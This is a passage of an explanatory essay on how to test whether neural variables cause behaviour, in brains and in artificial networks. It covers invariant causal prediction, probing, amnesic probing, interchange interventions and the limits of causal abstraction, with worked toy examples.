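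| Diagram | Recorded besides W and R | Does setting W change R? | Epiphenomenal by the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W ← C → R | C | no | yes |
| W ← C → R and W ← H → R | C | no | yes |
| C → W → M → R and C → R | C | yes | no |
| C → W → M → R and C → R | M | yes | no |
| C → W → M → R and C → R | C and M | yes | yes |
| M ← W ← H → R | M | no | no |

The definition instead concerns whether someone who already has a model of R and the recorded variables needs to change it when waves are set from outside. That can help in deciding which variables to keep in a model. But by the same standard, the retina would be epiphenomenal to a visual choice for anyone who had recorded every common cause and all the later activity through which the retina acts. The simpler comparison between P(R | do(W)) and P(R) does fit the ordinary meaning of a cause. Jalaldoust and Zabeh also describe this comparison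 and recommend designing experiments to test it.

Even then, the experimenter has to specify how to set the wave. An external electric field, rhythmic light on light-sensitive neurons and a drug could all produce the same power in a frequency band while changing different spikes. If their effects on behaviour differ, band power is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. "Wave" can also mean either the electric field or a summary of what many neurons are doing. An experimenter could in principle change the field without directly setting any spikes, and see whether neurons respond. But the neurons' activity makes up the summary rather than causing it, so the relevant test for a summary is whether a model that uses it agrees with a model of the neurons.

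### Relations that hold across people and conditions

Often nobody can set the neural variable in several ways to see whether the effect stays the same. Weichwald and Peters propose using the variation that experiments already contain. They call each person, session or task an environment. If environments differ in brain activity but not in how behaviour responds to its direct causes, then the distribution of R given all those direct causes should be the same in every environment. The test works as follows:

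1. Choose environments that are unlikely to change the equation for R.
2. For each set of candidate neural variables, fit a model of R in each environment.
3. Reject the set if the models differ. For linear models, compare the slopes and the variance of the errors.
4. Keep only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

The last step comes from a method called invariant causal prediction. If the candidates include all the direct causes of R and each test has a 5 per cent error rate, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every variable the method returns is a direct cause. If some variables are hidden, the variables returned are still very likely to be direct or indirect causes, assuming faithfulness.

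Models A, B and C show what the test can detect when nobody records alertness. In ordinary sessions, contrast and alertness each have variance 1, as before. In a second kind of session, only contrast has variance 4, and in a third, only alertness does. The last three columns give the slope of R on X.

| Model | Effect of X on R | Ordinary sessions | Contrast varies more | Alertness varies more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
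| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| The family member with b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Only Model B passes in all three kinds of session. Model C passes if the sessions differ only in contrast, because its two influences still cancel, so the neuron looks like a cause although it has no effect. Model C fails if the sessions differ in alertness, even though nobody measures alertness. In the last row, X does affect R but fails the test because alertness also affects R directly. A variable that fails may therefore still have an effect, because failing shows only that X is not the complete set of direct causes of R or that the environments changed the equation for R.

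A set of variables can pass the stability test even if it includes an effect of behaviour. Suppose X₁ → R → X₂, where R is the response and X₂ is sensory feedback from the movement, and the sessions differ only in how much X₁ varies. The set containing only X₁ passes, and so does the set containing both variables. The method keeps only the variables that both sets share, which leaves X₁, the true cause. If X₂ tracks the response very closely and trials are limited, X₂ alone may also appear to pass. The three sets then have no variable in common, so the method returns nothing, which is unhelpful but not wrong.

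Weichwald and Peters describe a similar case in which the environments also affect the path from R to X₂. A model with both variables predicts better than one with X₁ alone within one person, but may do much worse in a new person whose feedback differs.

For neural data, the hardest requirement to meet is probably that the equation for R stays the same across environments. People differ in how fast their muscles respond to the same brain activity, so comparing reaction times between people could lead the test to reject the true causes. Comparing sessions from one person is safer, although learning can still change the equation. The test also needs enough trials to detect differences between environments.

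The test can also help choose the variable. The average of the two opposing groups of neurons would fail it, because its slope changed from 1.2 to −1.2 between tasks, but the two groups treated as separate variables would pass. Sometimes a coarser variable does better. If a process that affects reaction time is mainly on the left side of the brain in some people and on the right in others, activity on the left will predict reaction time differently from person to person. Weichwald and Peters suggest that an average over both sides may then be more stable.

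They tried part of the approach on EEG recordings from nine people who imagined four kinds of movement. They used data from five people to build 120 decoders with different signals, frequency bands and settings, then tested the decoders on the other four. Ranking the decoders by how well they predicted the movements imagined by a person left out of training identified slightly better decoders for new people than ranking them on randomly chosen trials. This supports using separate people to judge whether a decoder will generalise. The decoders predicted which movement a person had been told to imagine, and that instruction came before the brain activity, so the experiment does not test whether the method finds causes of behaviour.

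## The same question in artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which computes a number from the outputs of earlier units. Researchers can read every unit's value on every input, and set any unit to any value without directly changing the others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or manipulate the small-scale variables so precisely. In a network, X is a quantity computed from the units, S is the input and R is the output.

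This access removes several of the difficulties described so far. No variable inside the system is hidden, so a researcher could tell Models A and B apart by setting X to 1 and reading R, without needing an instrument or faithfulness. The researcher can also rerun the same input with one unit changed to see what would have happened on that trial, which is impossible in an animal experiment.

A large network has too many units to describe one by one, so the researcher still has to summarise them. Setting a summary variable to a chosen value can be as ambiguous here as in the brain.

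### Probes

A probe is a decoding model trained on a network's internal activity. For example, it might predict whether a sentence is in the past tense. As with the brain, the network may not use information that a probe can decode. Researchers can test this directly in a network by training it on a task for which the information is useless.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. In one type of network, a probe still recovered tense from new sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 82.9 per cent when the same type of network was trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

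Much of this information came from the networks' initial word representations, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial representations, the two figures fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above chance and nearly equal. In a simpler test, networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

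### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went further by removing a property and measuring the effect on behaviour. They studied BERT, an early language model. When BERT saw a full sentence, it could name a given word in it 94 per cent of the time. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, deleted the directions of activity that the classifier used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could predict the property better than guessing. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. All figures in the table are percentages.

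| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11 | 76 | 7 | 12 |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 13 | 90 | 12 | 56 |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 32 | 92 | 62 | 90 |
| Type of name | 86 | 94 | 83 | 93 |
| Start of a phrase | 59 | 85 | 94 | 94 |
| End of a phrase | 59 | 83 | 94 | 94 |

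Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundaries show that decodable information doesn't always matter, since a probe could find them easily and removing them did no harm.

The large effects are harder to interpret. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for three of the properties. For grammatical relations and fine-grained parts of speech, the random control did more damage than the targeted removal, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT used either property.

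They then tried two more selective methods, which removed 41 directions for grammatical relations instead of 779. Word accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 79 with one method and 87 with the other, while the random controls lowered it by less than a point. These results are much better evidence that BERT uses the property, but they make the effect look far smaller. The drop with one selective method is still about twice the drop with the other, which suggests that "removing grammatical relations" is an ambiguous manipulation, as setting total cholesterol is. All three methods leave behind any information that a linear classifier cannot detect. Elazar and colleagues urge caution about causal interpretations, because their classifiers may have relied on features that only correlate with the property.

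### Copying activity from one run to another

Instead of deleting a variable, a researcher can give it a different value taken from another run. This is an interchange intervention. The researcher starts with a causal diagram of how the network might solve its task, and a guess about which activity carries each variable. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input.
2. Run it on a source input and record the activity thought to carry the variable.
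3. Run the base input again, replacing that activity with the recorded activity.
4. Check whether the output is the one the diagram predicts when its variable takes the source's value.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. If the network and the diagram agree under all matching interventions, the diagram is a causal abstraction of the network. Rubenstein and colleagues defined this same kind of agreement between fine and coarse models.

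Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It may first compute P = a + b and then add c, or it may first compute Q = b + c and then add a. Both methods give the right total for every input, so we cannot tell from the network's ordinary outputs which one it uses.

Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 7). The source has P = 9 and Q = 12. If the copied activity carries P, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it carries Q, the output should be 1 + 12 = 13. A source of (4, 5, 6) would not distinguish the two hypotheses, because the output should be 12 under both.

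Now suppose the network has two middle units, neither of which carries P alone:

u = P + 2c; v = 2P − c; R = (3u + v)/5.

| Activity copied from the source | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| u | 23 | 3 | 14.4 |
| v | 9 | 11 | 7.6 |
| u and v | 23 | 11 | 16 |
| The combination (u + 2v)/5 | 15 | 15 | 12 |

The combination (u + 2v)/5 always equals P, and (2u − v)/5 always equals c. In the last row, P comes from the source and c from the base, and the output is 12, as predicted. A researcher who copied only single units would wrongly conclude that nothing in this layer carries P.

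Real networks are often like this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of single units that carried the two intermediate results, but the algorithm fitted the network once they rotated the axes of a layer's activity, as the combinations of u and v do.

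*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network's outputs can match a diagram's under corresponding interventions without showing where in the network each variable is. A stricter definition therefore assigns each variable in the diagram its own separate part of the network, usually after a change of axes. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns the change of axes by adjusting it until as many swaps as possible give the predicted output.

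### When any algorithm can be made to fit

The main objection is that this search can succeed too easily. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, if the map between activity and variables is unrestricted. The theorem also requires that the inputs can be listed, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that each layer has at least one state leading to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

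The idea behind the theorem is that a layer whose activity differs for every input identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute from it any variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, the map can put the layer into whatever state makes the later units produce the predicted answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They gave language models text that introduced Juana and Kristi and ended with a phrase such as "Kristi gave it to", then looked for a variable recording the order of the names. With flexible non-linear maps, the swaps gave the predicted output every time in models whose weights were still random. The maps also fitted the algorithm, though less closely, to small trained models that had never learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect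 score only in the fully trained model. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task itself.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but researchers may still fail to find it. For one algorithm on the equality task, even the non-linear maps scored only about 50 per cent, apparently because they were too small. Maps that succeed on the training sentences may also not generalise to others. The language-model maps failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

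Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply on this kind of failure. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, such a network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use the map to control the output. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should let researchers predict what the network will do on new inputs, and perhaps after further training. They cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

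The reply is reasonable, but if we accept it, a perfect score on swaps no longer shows that the network solves the task the way the diagram describes. At a minimum, a researcher should run the same search on an untrained network and test the resulting map on new kinds of input.

### States that never normally occur

Restricting the map to linear combinations does not remove the problem either. Consider another network that adds a, b and c. One unit, T, holds the whole total. A second, P, holds a + b, but no later unit reads it. A third, D, is 0 for every input, though it would affect the output if it ever changed:

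R = T + 2D.

Suppose a researcher copies the combination P + D from the source and leaves P − D unchanged. With the earlier inputs, P + D becomes 9 and P − D stays at 3, so P becomes 6 and D becomes 3. T is still 6, so the output is 6 + 2 × 3 = 12, as predicted. The same swap gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, so testing more pairs would not reveal the mistake. The network carries P but never uses it, and the swap creates a path from P to the output through a unit that is normally inactive.

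*Parasite Features* (2026) studies errors of this kind, in which a linear map links causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable in the diagram. In one of its tasks, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible linear maps were more likely to find false pathways, but simple rotations could not recover meaningful variables in some harder tasks.

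Copying values from real runs can still put the network in a state that no input produces, even though it is meant to keep the network close to its normal activity. Geiger and colleagues restrict their tests to values that some real input produces, but this restriction applies to each copied part separately, not to the combination. In the network with u and v, copying the combination that carries P gives the state (15, 15), which also occurs whenever a + b = 9 and c = 3. Copying u alone gives (23, 3), which no whole-number input produces. In the network with the silent unit, checking whether D ever changes in ordinary runs would reveal the problem.

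### When later components compensate

Attention heads move information between words in a language model. In 2024 work that Hu and colleagues discuss, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that when they disabled attention heads, later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. Elazar and colleagues saw a related effect in BERT. After they removed information about coarse parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

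In the monkeys with a silenced parietal area, compensation developed over hundreds of trials. A trained network's weights stay fixed during such a test, so its later components compensate within a single run, just by responding to their changed inputs. For example, let

M = 1 − 0.7X; R = X + M.

When X is 1, M is 0.3 and R is 1.3. Setting X to 0 raises M to 1, so R falls by only 0.3, to 1. This is the total effect of removing X. If the researcher also holds M at 0.3, R falls by 1, to 0.3, which is the direct effect. Both are valid measures of X's effect, and in a network the researcher can obtain both. In an animal, researchers can rarely hold every later area at its usual activity.

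### Information that is present, used or given a role

Hu and colleagues argue that research on artificial neural networks is repeating the history of neuroscience and should borrow its distinctions. Researchers in both fields first looked for single units that responded to recognisable things, then found that this selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance, although changing some selective units did alter behaviour. Hu and colleagues pair Grootswagers and colleagues' brain scans with the two probing studies as examples of information that is present in a system without evidence that the system uses it.

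They also distinguish whether something is used from what role it plays. Disabling an attention head can show that the network uses it but not what it contributes, as with silencing the songbird region Nif. The network with the silent unit shows both distinctions. P is present but unused. T is used, since copying it changes the output to 16, but it carries the whole total rather than the partial sum.

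Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by stating what operation it performs and predicting where an intervention should and should not have an effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that a variable that represents something should be able to represent it wrongly. If the combination carrying P came out as 8 when a + b was 9, making the total one too low, the mistaken value would explain the wrong answer. But a more complicated diagram could include the mistake as part of its rule and fit the network better. Calling it a mistake means preferring the simpler diagram despite its worse fit.

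If some activity in the adding network carries P and the network uses it, at least three predictions follow. Copying that activity should change the output by the difference in a + b. Copying it from a source with the same a + b but a different c should change nothing. Holding a unit at the value it has in every ordinary run should not remove the effect of copying. The network with the silent unit satisfies the first two predictions but fails the third, because the output stays at 6 when D is held at 0.
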